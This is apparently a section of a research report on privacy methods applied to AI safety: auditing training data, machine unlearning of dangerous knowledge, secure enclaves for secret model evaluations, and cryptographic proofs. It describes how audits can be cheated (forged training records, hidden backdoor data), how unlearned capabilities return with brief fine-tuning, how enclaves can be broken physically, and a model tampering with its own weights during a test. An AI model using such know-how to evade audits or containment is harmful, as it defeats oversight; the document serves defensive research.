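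Choi and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. They could distinguish honest training from training that skipped as little as 5 percent of a stretch. They also detected a developer that spliced two training runs together to hide the data used in the second, because the model's memory of earlier examples ended abruptly at the splice. The memorization signal was clearer in larger models. With 1 percent sampling, the new tests used about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, not counting any stretches that the inspector repeats.

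The memorization test's main weakness for catastrophic risk is that it cannot detect secretly added data, because the inspector can only score examples they know about. Repeating part of the training can expose an addition, but only if the inspector chooses the part that contains it. When Choi and colleagues added computer code amounting to 5 percent of the data in one segment of training, the weights changed enough to look suspicious. They concede that a developer could hide a modest amount of data in a few segments, and that the method cannot yet detect backdoors. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, and an addition that small would probably go unnoticed.

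The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data, so there is no complete dataset to fingerprint in advance. This gap is serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to build reasoning models and agents. The signal also weakens toward the end of training. The inspector needs the weights, data and code, which a developer may refuse to hand over unless there is a secure place to examine them. Training with differential privacy might weaken the signal as well, but Choi and colleagues leave that question to later research.

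Checking training data draws more on privacy and security research than the work on contamination or refusals does. Choi and colleagues built on "proof of learning", a 2021 method for showing that someone did the work of training a model. One of its inventors, Christopher Choquette-Choo, later worked on extracting training data from ChatGPT. Other researchers had found ways to cheat proof of learning. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how a forger can construct a false training record with different data that produces the same model. The developer could then claim that it had never trained on someone's records, or on a forbidden paper. Choi and colleagues tie the order of the data to its fingerprint partly to prevent this.

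Measuring whether a model does better on its own training examples is an older and more general idea than privacy research, so someone would probably have applied it to inspections anyway. But without the earlier work on forgery, the first version might have been much easier to cheat. The project's funding came from a Canadian government scholarship and fellowships from Open Philanthropy, a private funder of AI safety research, rather than from a privacy program.

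## Machine unlearning: deleting data and removing dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove data or capabilities from a trained model at a lower cost than training a new one without the offending text. Removing specific data, such as a patient's record that the model has memorized, is called data deletion. Capability removal is meant to eliminate a dangerous ability, such as giving detailed help with culturing pathogens.

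### Why neither goal achieves the other

Suppose a model trains on three documents, which state that Ana is Ben's mother, that Ana is Carla's mother, and that Ben and Carla are siblings. Even if the developer deletes the third document perfectly, the model can still infer that Ben and Carla are siblings from the other two. The deletion has succeeded, because a model that had never trained on the third document could make the same inference. But it doesn't help anyone who wanted to remove that knowledge from the model.

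*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) measured this problem with facts about families. Preventing a model from inferring one deleted relationship sometimes required removing more than 10 facts. None of the four unlearning methods, each tested on four language models, removed 80 percent of the facts that had to go while keeping 80 percent of the others. A dangerous laboratory technique may likewise follow from several papers that never state it.

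Removing a capability can also fail to delete data. A model might fail every question about viruses while someone testing its weights could still detect that a particular virologist's email was in the training data. Developers often don't know which documents gave a model its knowledge, so they work from sample documents on the subject, some of which the model may never have trained on.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate names. They call data deletion "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a concept or behavior. The difference lies in the model that each goal takes as its standard. Let A be a training procedure, D the full dataset and F the records to delete. A deletion procedure U takes the trained model A(D) and should produce something very close to A(D without F). One common definition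 borrows its form from differential privacy. For any set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. For capability removal, the standard is a model trained without any example of the unwanted behavior, although the developer can supply only a sample of such examples. The two goals coincide if the sample happens to be complete.

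Under this definition, deleting a single record from a model trained with differential privacy takes no further work, because that record hardly influenced the model. Removing a capability might still require changing the model a great deal.

### From privacy law to sharded retraining

Research on unlearning began with data deletion. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but removing a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has memorized it. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, for systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that in their method, the algorithm learns from a small number of sums computed from the data, not from the individual records. A simple spam filter, for example,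 may need only the number of times each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. To delete an email, the developer subtracts its words from the counts and recalculates the filter, which produces exactly the filter that would have resulted without the email.

Neural networks don't allow this, because each training step depends on all the steps before it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, found a way around the problem by limiting how much of a system any record can affect. Their method, sharded retraining, works as follows:

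1. Divide the data at random into shards, say 20, with each record in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within each shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save the weights before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, run all 20 models and take a majority vote.
5. To delete a record, return to the weights saved before its slice and retrain that one model without it.

One deletion affects one shard, so retraining takes a twentieth of the computation of the original training. Slicing lowers the average further, to about a thirtieth, because the developer rarely has to retrain a shard from the beginning.

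The savings shrink when many people ask for deletion at once. With 20 requests, a given shard escapes each one with probability 19/20, and escapes all of them with probability (19/20)^20, or about 36 percent. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

20 × (1 − (19/20)^20) ≈ 13

which is nearly two thirds of the whole training. With 60 requests it is about 19 shards out of 20. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit runs out at roughly three deletions per shard.

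They tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It handled 8 deletions from records of shopping purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder test with a thousand categories of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had seen too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on public data recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the developer then can't delete any of that public data with this method.

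The method's great strength is that its guarantee doesn't depend on testing the finished model, because the weights are retrained without the deleted record. Bourtoule and colleagues require deletion to meet this stricter standard, which differential privacy doesn't satisfy. Differential privacy limits a record's influence without reducing it to zero. Setting ε = 0 would remove that influence, but the model could then learn nothing.

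A vote among 20 language models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, would be a poor replacement for one good model. Much of the recent work on efficient deletion still concerns smaller systems. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) extends sharded retraining for image classifiers. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) presents a faster method and tests it mainly on small neural networks and logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

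Nicolas Papernot, one of the inventors of sharded retraining, now co-directs the Canadian research program on AI safety. Papernot told Brooks (2024), in an interview for *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, that "our research on privacy-preserving AI led us to research machine unlearning". Papernot described unlearning as removing data from AI systems and called it an essential consideration for deploying chatbots. This is first-hand evidence that privacy research led to work on data deletion, but not that it produced a way to remove dangerous capabilities.

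### The WMDP benchmark

The best-known attempt at capability removal came from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing questions about how to build weapons would have helped attackers, so the experts asked about related knowledge, such as techniques someone would need to learn first. The first version had 4,157 questions, and later studies use 3,668.

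Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that doesn't know the answers probably can't help much with a weapon, while one that does may still be unable to combine them into a workable plan.

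The method that came with the benchmark acts on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on two collections of text, one about dangerous subjects and one harmless, to make this sum as small as possible:

‖new activations on dangerous text − target‖² + α × ‖new activations on harmless text − old activations on harmless text‖²

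The first term pushes the model toward activations that are useless for answering dangerous questions, the second preserves its behavior on other text, and α sets the balance between them. The original version derived the target activations by comparing the model's activations when a prompt described it as a novice and as an expert. RMU, the version that later researchers tested, pushes the activations in a random direction.

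The table shows the original results, as percentages of correct answers. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The knowledge also seemed hard to recover. Li and colleagues used software that searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

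However, unlearning also removed much of Zephyr-7B's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage. They suggested that companies could give the public the altered model and let approved researchers use the original.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

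Li and colleagues designed their method for companies that keep their weights secret. Someone who can fine-tune the model can easily undo the removal. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model treated with RMU on just 10 examples unrelated to the dangerous material. Its biology score rose from 29.9 percent to 61.6 percent, close to the 64.4 percent it scored before the removal. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. Memorized novels likewise remain in a model that has been trained to refuse requests for them.

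Some of a recovered score could come from skill at guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions. But 61.6 percent is well above that, and a more careful experiment also suggests that recovered scores reflect more than guessing.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested unlearning on facts that a model could not infer from one another. Knowing the years of other events, for example, doesn't tell anyone whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. They tried to remove five groups of 157 facts from a model, retrained it on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. If the removal had worked, the retraining should not have helped. But whenever the removal left the model's other abilities largely intact,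 the model regained at least 88 percent of its original accuracy, whichever method they used. The results were similar for historical dates, general knowledge and questions from WMDP.

Deeb and Roger also found that tests can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is. Many researchers test a method by teaching a model invented facts and then trying to remove them. These may be easier to remove than facts the model learned in its original training, which are the ones that matter for weapons.

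An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) helps explain these failures. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. Its outputs no longer showed that it knew Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

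This result also matters for data deletion, because the privacy definition compares the weights of two models, and a model may produce the right outputs without satisfying it. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot until it stops repeating someone's address has weaker grounds for saying the address is gone than one who uses sharded retraining.

Newer methods resist relearning better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a technique called MCU to several existing methods. After retraining, models treated this way regained less accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions than models treated with the existing methods alone. In further tests on two kinds of model, adding MCU to a strong earlier combination reduced recovery without harming general knowledge. But much of this research still uses small models. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which combines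 erasing knowledge with refusal, describes Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, as the standard model for WMDP.

### Problems that a perfect method would still have

Better resistance to retraining would not be enough. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge. For example, a model that has unlearned every example of a security exploit may still know enough programming to write one. This is the siblings problem on a larger scale, and it should get worse as models reason better, because they can derive more from the knowledge that remains.

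Much of the knowledge is also useful. A doctor and a terrorist may ask the same question about a virus, and removing the answer withholds it from both. Barez and colleagues add that a model may need dangerous knowledge to behave safely. A model that has unlearned a type of software vulnerability may fail to detect it in code it is writing.

Unlearning is even less useful against a misaligned model. Barez and colleagues consider removing a model's knowledge of its own training and circumstances, which it might use to deceive its developers. But they doubt that removing selected knowledge can reliably correct a model's values, because those values emerge from its knowledge and abilities as a whole. By contrast, they call privacy unlearning's "most viable application".

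### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biology in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter on the training data. The filter first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, and about 8 percent did. The strongest version removed all of these documents. A more selective version used a small language model, for part of the training, to judge which of them were dangerous. This second check used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

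The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the filtered models still had much less knowledge of dangerous biology than the unfiltered one. Earlier defenses had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles activations in much the same way as RMU. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

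Filtering failed when the model could read the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper doesn't need a model to find it. This is less reassuring if an AI agent can search the web, read hundreds of papers and explain how to apply them.

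The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights secret. The company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted researcher, such as a doctor, is using it, so that the researcher gets answers the public can't.

Developers have to filter data before training, so filtering can't repair an existing model, but a method from Lee and colleagues can. They suppress the unwanted capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model, with random starting weights, to imitate the suppressed one (a process called distillation). The new model learns the suppressed model's behavior without inheriting the knowledge hidden in that model's weights. In tests on Korean text and on multiplication and division, the new model was much slower to relearn the missing skill, and sometimes nearly as slow as a model that had never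 had it.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and then repairing it. They replace each weight with

(1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

and then train the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.8 with a random number of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.35. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also needed someone to label only 0.01 percent of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering has to sort all of it.

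Those figures come from small models trained for the experiment. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used an existing model with 2 billion weights. The method made dangerous knowledge harder to restore but lowered the model's general knowledge score by nearly 5 points, and some other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect that they trained the damaged model too little, since they used only a tiny fraction as much text as its original training. A large developer could afford more training. Many large developers already distill their models to make them cheaper to run, so they could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

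### What privacy research contributed

Safety researchers took the form of the problem from work on data deletion: remove the influence of some data from a trained model, preserve everything else, and compare the result with a model that never saw the data. They also took some ways of checking the result. One of these, measuring how fast a model relearns what was removed, later exposed the weakness of RMU. Deeb and Roger trace this test to papers from 2020, which Triantafillou and colleagues list among the research motivated by the right to be forgotten.

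The usual audit for data deletion is a membership inference attack, which tests whether the deleted records still leave a trace in the model. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that this test can't show that a capability is gone, because a model with no trace of the sample documents may still retain knowledge of the subject from others. An auditor who relied on the test could therefore certify a dangerous model as safe.

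Unlearning methods have also transferred poorly. When Li and colleagues tried three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B, its biology score fell only to between 45 and 60 percent, and it lost more general knowledge than it did under their own method. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a study by Goel and others in which methods built for data deletion failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples in a dataset. Someone removing knowledge of weapons will nearly always have found only some of the relevant examples too.

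The guarantees are the largest loss. Sharded retraining gives certainty because the developer can list the records to delete. The guarantee would also apply to a dangerous capability if a developer could list every document behind it, but those documents would be scattered across all 20 shards, so every shard would need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the records that people are most likely to want deleted, and a developer could similarly put all the risky biology into one shard. But a developer who can identify those documents before training can leave them out, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The most robust method so far is therefore close to training a model without the data, the compute-intensive baseline that researchers invented unlearning to avoid.

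Funding for capability removal also came largely from people already concerned with AI safety. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helped lead the WMDP project. Lee had support from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, both private funders of AI safety work. Deeb and Roger did their research through AI safety organizations, and several of O'Brien's colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which is publicly funded, though not as a privacy program. Without the earlier privacy research, these people would probably still have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, since the motive is obvious once a model has such knowledge, but they might have started later and taken longer to find good tests.

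Privacy funders can fairly claim to have helped start the field. Some spending tallies list unlearning as a safety category, but not every new unlearning grant contributes to safety. Deleting customers' purchases from a small model more quickly, for example, will do almost nothing about weapons. But a project that tries to remove a subject from a language model and then tests whether retraining brings it back could be useful for safety, even if a privacy program pays for it.

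## Secure enclaves: testing a model that must stay secret

To test whether retraining restores a dangerous capability, an outside evaluator needs the model's weights, which developers of leading models rarely share. A simpler test only involves asking the model questions, but those questions normally go to the developer's servers and may end up in later training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Contracts and promises to keep no logs help, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to honor them.

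The developer loads a model's weights into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, and the evaluator loads the test questions. Only a result they have agreed on comes out.

### How an enclave keeps two secrets at once

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. That company could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer requested and return false results. An enclave guards against both:

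1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh encryption key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.
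3. As the software loads, each layer computes a digital fingerprint of the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program.
4. The developer and the evaluator each send the enclave a random number and ask for an attestation. The chip signs a report containing that number (which proves the report is new), the fingerprints, and a public key the enclave has just made.
5. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. If they match, it uses the enclave's public key to open an encrypted connection and sends its secrets.
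6. The enclave runs the agreed program, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

A fingerprint means little unless people know which software produces it. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who builds it gets the same file, and therefore the same fingerprint. Then even one honest person who rebuilds the software and gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution.

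Attestation identifies the code but does not make it safe. An attested program could still send the evaluator's questions to the developer, so both parties need to know what the program can do. In the simplest case, they read all of its code. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the old puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both can read a short program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything.

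Testing a model is harder because the code that runs it contains trade secrets, and the evaluator's method of analysis may too. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data over a network, so the evaluator can be confident, without learning how the model works, that the hidden code will not leak the questions.

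The parties also have to agree carefully on what the program will output, because a program that prints the model's weights can be attested as easily as one that prints a test score.

### A rehearsal with public data

The first trial between two organizations took place in 2024. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, had already partnered with the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how OpenMined, the institute and Anthropic tested the method. To avoid risking real secrets, they used GPT-2 in place of one of Anthropic's models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions.

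The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, the first AI chip to offer this kind of protection. The participants coordinated the test with PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the dataset, with the right format but invented contents. Both organizations reviewed and approved the code. Their computers then sent the real files to the enclave over encrypted connections, and only the researcher received the result.

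The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96 percent of the time preparing and approving the computation, even though everyone was on the same call. Some of them asked for a simpler sign that the enclave was secure, like the padlock in a web browser.

Both organizations had to trust the chip makers, along with the Microsoft and Nvidia services that checked the attestation. Using another service would have meant trusting whoever ran it. Anthropic could still read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could still see the model's full design. A company might not agree to reveal the design of an unreleased model.

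Beers and Toner concluded from the trial that extending this setup to the largest models would take only engineering work, because the basic research problems had been solved. That conclusion was optimistic, since the trial's organizers wanted more research on whether the timing of messages between chips could reveal the secrets of a model running on a large cluster. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenMined thanks the center for early support of PySyft in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

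### Testing Gemini with unreleased questions

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which both sides had something to protect. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the former privacy technology center, used its own unreleased prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. The other tester was AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI. *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage) explains that AVERI doesn't want companies to be the only ones vouching for their own safeguards.

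AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that MLCommons maintains. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The table compares AVERI's test with the 2024 trial.

| | 2024 trial | AVERI's 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, secret weights |
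| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased MLCommons prompts |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Chips | AMD processor, Nvidia H100 | Intel processor, Nvidia H100 |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Code that one side could not inspect | None | Part of Google's code for running the model |

AVERI knew and accepted that it still had to trust Google a good deal. Google owned the model, operated the cloud and checked the attestation. It also supplied code that AVERI could not fully inspect, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders cannot build an identical copy because that requires private signing keys.

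The arrangement therefore protects the prompts better against accidental leaks than against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. The prompts never passed through an ordinary system whose logs might later become training data, which is probably the more common way for tests to leak. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read them, but AVERI could not have ruled it out by checking the code. The pilot was also a weaker test of how well the arrangement protects Google's weights, since they never left Google's own cloud.

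Trask and colleagues give no price, running time or scores for the Gemini tests. They cite an Nvidia estimate that the protection slows computation by less than 5 percent, so a test that normally takes 10 hours would take at most about half an hour longer. One party starts the enclave and pays for it, but that party's only special power is to switch it off. As in 2024, the main expense was people's time, here spent on legal agreements and code review.

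Larger models will be harder to test. Flash-Lite ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes, which would require at least 13 such chips with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of chips next.

### Who paid for it

Most of the money for these trials came from philanthropy aimed at AI risk. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began with a grant of $28,320 for research on how privacy technology could serve AI safety. In September 2023 it recommended $6 million for audit software, according to *OpenMined* (2023), a listing by Good Ventures, the foundation that made the grant. Good Ventures also lists a later grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined to use PySyft and secure enclaves to evaluate the most advanced models. Open Philanthropy filed all three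 grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

The largest of these grants is about $5.5 million a year for one organization, while NSF's Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice program is spending about $3.5 million a year on ten teams. The Sloan Foundation (2021) had earlier funded the same community for a different purpose. Its economics program gave $648,000 for OpenMined's privacy software to help researchers study sensitive data without copying it.

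Governments have taken part mainly as evaluators and research partners. On March 27, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The two organizations will study how to evaluate AI when the model, data or test must stay confidential, for commercial or national security reasons, for example. Under US law, an agency can contribute staff and equipment to this type of agreement but cannot pay its partner.

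The agreement could help CAISI test models for dangerous capabilities, but NIST does not mention catastrophic risk. It gives AI's effects on the workforce and on productivity as examples of what the work might measure. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards, so they will not require any company to open its models to testing.

Privacy research outside AI safety did contribute experience with enclaves. MLCommons had already used Google's enclave service to evaluate encrypted medical imaging models, in a project that lets hospitals test AI without sharing patients' data. The enclaves themselves are commercial products that chip makers sell to cloud companies and their customers.

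### From a secret test to a safer model

A secret test can still be inadequate. AVERI's prompts checked whether Gemini would produce harmful content, but a model that refuses may still have knowledge that fine-tuning would bring out, as it did with memorized novels. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title. An enclave could host more thorough tests because it contains the model's weights. Trask and colleagues list several that need the weights, such as examining a model's activations or changing them to steer its behavior. An evaluator could also fine-tune the model inside the enclave to see whether a supposedly removed capability returns. The Gemini pilots included no such tests, but making them possible may be the best reason to develop enclaves for evaluating dangerous models, since companies are unlikely to allow them any other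 way.

Secrecy also does not stop a developer from trying many versions of a model. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and published the best score. If a developer submitted 27 equally safe versions to a secret test, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score would be about 2 points too high on average. The evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by reporting every one. PySyft helps because the parties decide in advance who receives each result.

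In AVERI's test, attestation covered the software that produced Gemini's answers but not the grades. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so readers have to trust AVERI's judgment. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, which makes a failure harder to fix. If a model gave dangerous advice about a pathogen, the evaluator would have to reveal something about the question to help the developer correct the problem.

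The public may also be using a different model from the one that passed. An enclave attests to its software before it loads the weights as data, so it would also need to compute a fingerprint of the weights and attach it to the test result. The developer could then serve the public from enclaves that attest to the same fingerprint. Beers and Toner list protection against swapped models as a possible future feature. The same weights can behave differently with different instructions, filters or tools, so the attestation would have to cover those too.

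Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also contain a very capable model during a cybersecurity test. If the model altered its own weights or the software around it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the fingerprints they describe are taken when the software loads. Catching a later change would require repeated checks while the model runs, using a mechanism the model cannot tamper with.

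### Breaking the hardware

Enclaves have a long record of security flaws. Researchers have extracted secrets from them by observing a processor's timing and other side effects, and by causing faults in it. Manufacturers have fixed many of these flaws, but a newer attack is especially relevant to the Gemini pilots.

SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from the traffic it recorded. The attack works against the Intel and AMD technology used in the two OpenMined trials. An attacker can also use the keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, and could then run a model without protection while producing an attestation that looks genuine.

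This undermines Trask and colleagues' argument that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave, and that a cloud company could not read the data even by physically inspecting the memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but no help from the manufacturer. OffSeq's *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD* notes that nobody is known to have used it outside research, and that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their enclaves are meant to resist.

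In the Gemini tests, the enclave was supposed to hide the prompts from Google, which had physical access to the machines. Google seems unlikely to attack its own data center to read a set of test questions, given the harm it would suffer if caught. An evaluator with more sensitive questions could insist on a data center that neither side owns, like the one used in the 2024 trial.

A hostile government is a more serious threat. It can demand entry to any data center on its territory, and may have the skill and a strong motive to attack the hardware. Enclaves therefore provide weak evidence between rival states unless both can guard the machines. Researchers are also working on checks that rely less on the chip maker. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap of a May meeting held by the safety organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, lists physical sensors, repeating parts of a computation,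 and cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware.

### Keeping weights from thieves

The sealed memory that hides weights from an evaluator can also protect them from theft. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company normally runs the risk that the company's staff, or anyone who breaks into its systems, will steal the weights. With an enclave, the developer can check the attestation before sending the encrypted weights, so that an intruder who copies the machine's memory gets nothing usable.

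This could reduce catastrophic risk even if nobody designs a good test, because someone who steals a dangerous model can fine-tune away its refusals and run it where no company can monitor it. But an enclave only protects the weights while they are inside it, so it does not stop a thief who breaks into the computers where the developer trains and stores the model. A thief could also bribe an employee who holds the keys or exploit a flaw in the enclave's own software. A spy agency with physical access to the machines might be able to use an attack like the one from Purdue and Georgia Tech.

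Developers have a strong commercial reason to pay for this protection themselves, because their weights are so valuable. Chip makers and cloud companies have less reason to look for weaknesses in products they sell as secure, and university researchers found this one. A public grant may therefore do more to protect dangerous models by paying people to attack enclaves than by funding another system that uses them.

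## Cryptographic proofs about how a model was trained or run

An enclave keeps data secret only until someone breaks the chip. Multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of sealed hardware, so nobody can defeat them by tampering with a processor. They take far more computing time than an enclave, although the time needed for zero-knowledge proofs has fallen a lot since 2025.

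### Adding secret numbers

Multi-party computation can keep each party's input secret by splitting it into shares. Suppose three countries want to know how many AI chips they own in total, but none will reveal its own number. In thousands, A has 12, B has 30 and C has 8. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so that 133 becomes 33. Each country then splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it. A splits 12 into 45, 81 and 86, whose sum, 212, becomes 12. A keeps one share and sends one to each of the other countries.

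| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's 12 | 45 | 81 | 86 |
| Shares of B's 30 | 17 | 64 | 49 |
| Shares of C's 8 | 71 | 22 | 15 |
| Sum, last two digits | 33 | 67 | 50 |

The countries publish only the bottom row, which adds up to 150, or 50 modulo 100, so together they have 50,000 chips. B has seen one of A's shares, 81, which is consistent with any number A might have. The method doesn't stop a country from lying about its own chips, so someone still has to count them.

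Each country can add its shares without sending messages, but the countries have to exchange data to multiply two secret numbers. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the method's overhead to this communication. In principle, an evaluator and a developer could use the method to run a secret test on a secret model without an enclave.

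### Computing on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, a server can work on data it cannot read. A toy version shows how. Suppose a user's secret key is the number 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the user adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key:

3 + 20 + 57 × 1,001 = 57,080

4 + 10 + 83 × 1,001 = 83,097

The server receives only the results. It adds them and returns 140,177. The user divides by 1,001, gets a remainder of 37, and reads its last digit, 7. If the server multiplies them instead, the product, 4,743,176,760, leaves a remainder of 322, which ends in 2, as does 3 × 4 = 12.

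But the remainders grow quickly, here from 23 and 14 to 322. Multiplying by the encrypted 4 again would bring the remainder to 4,508. That is larger than the key, so the user would read a 4 instead of the correct 8. Real systems use much larger numbers and different mathematics, but they also have to keep errors from growing, which is one reason they are slow.

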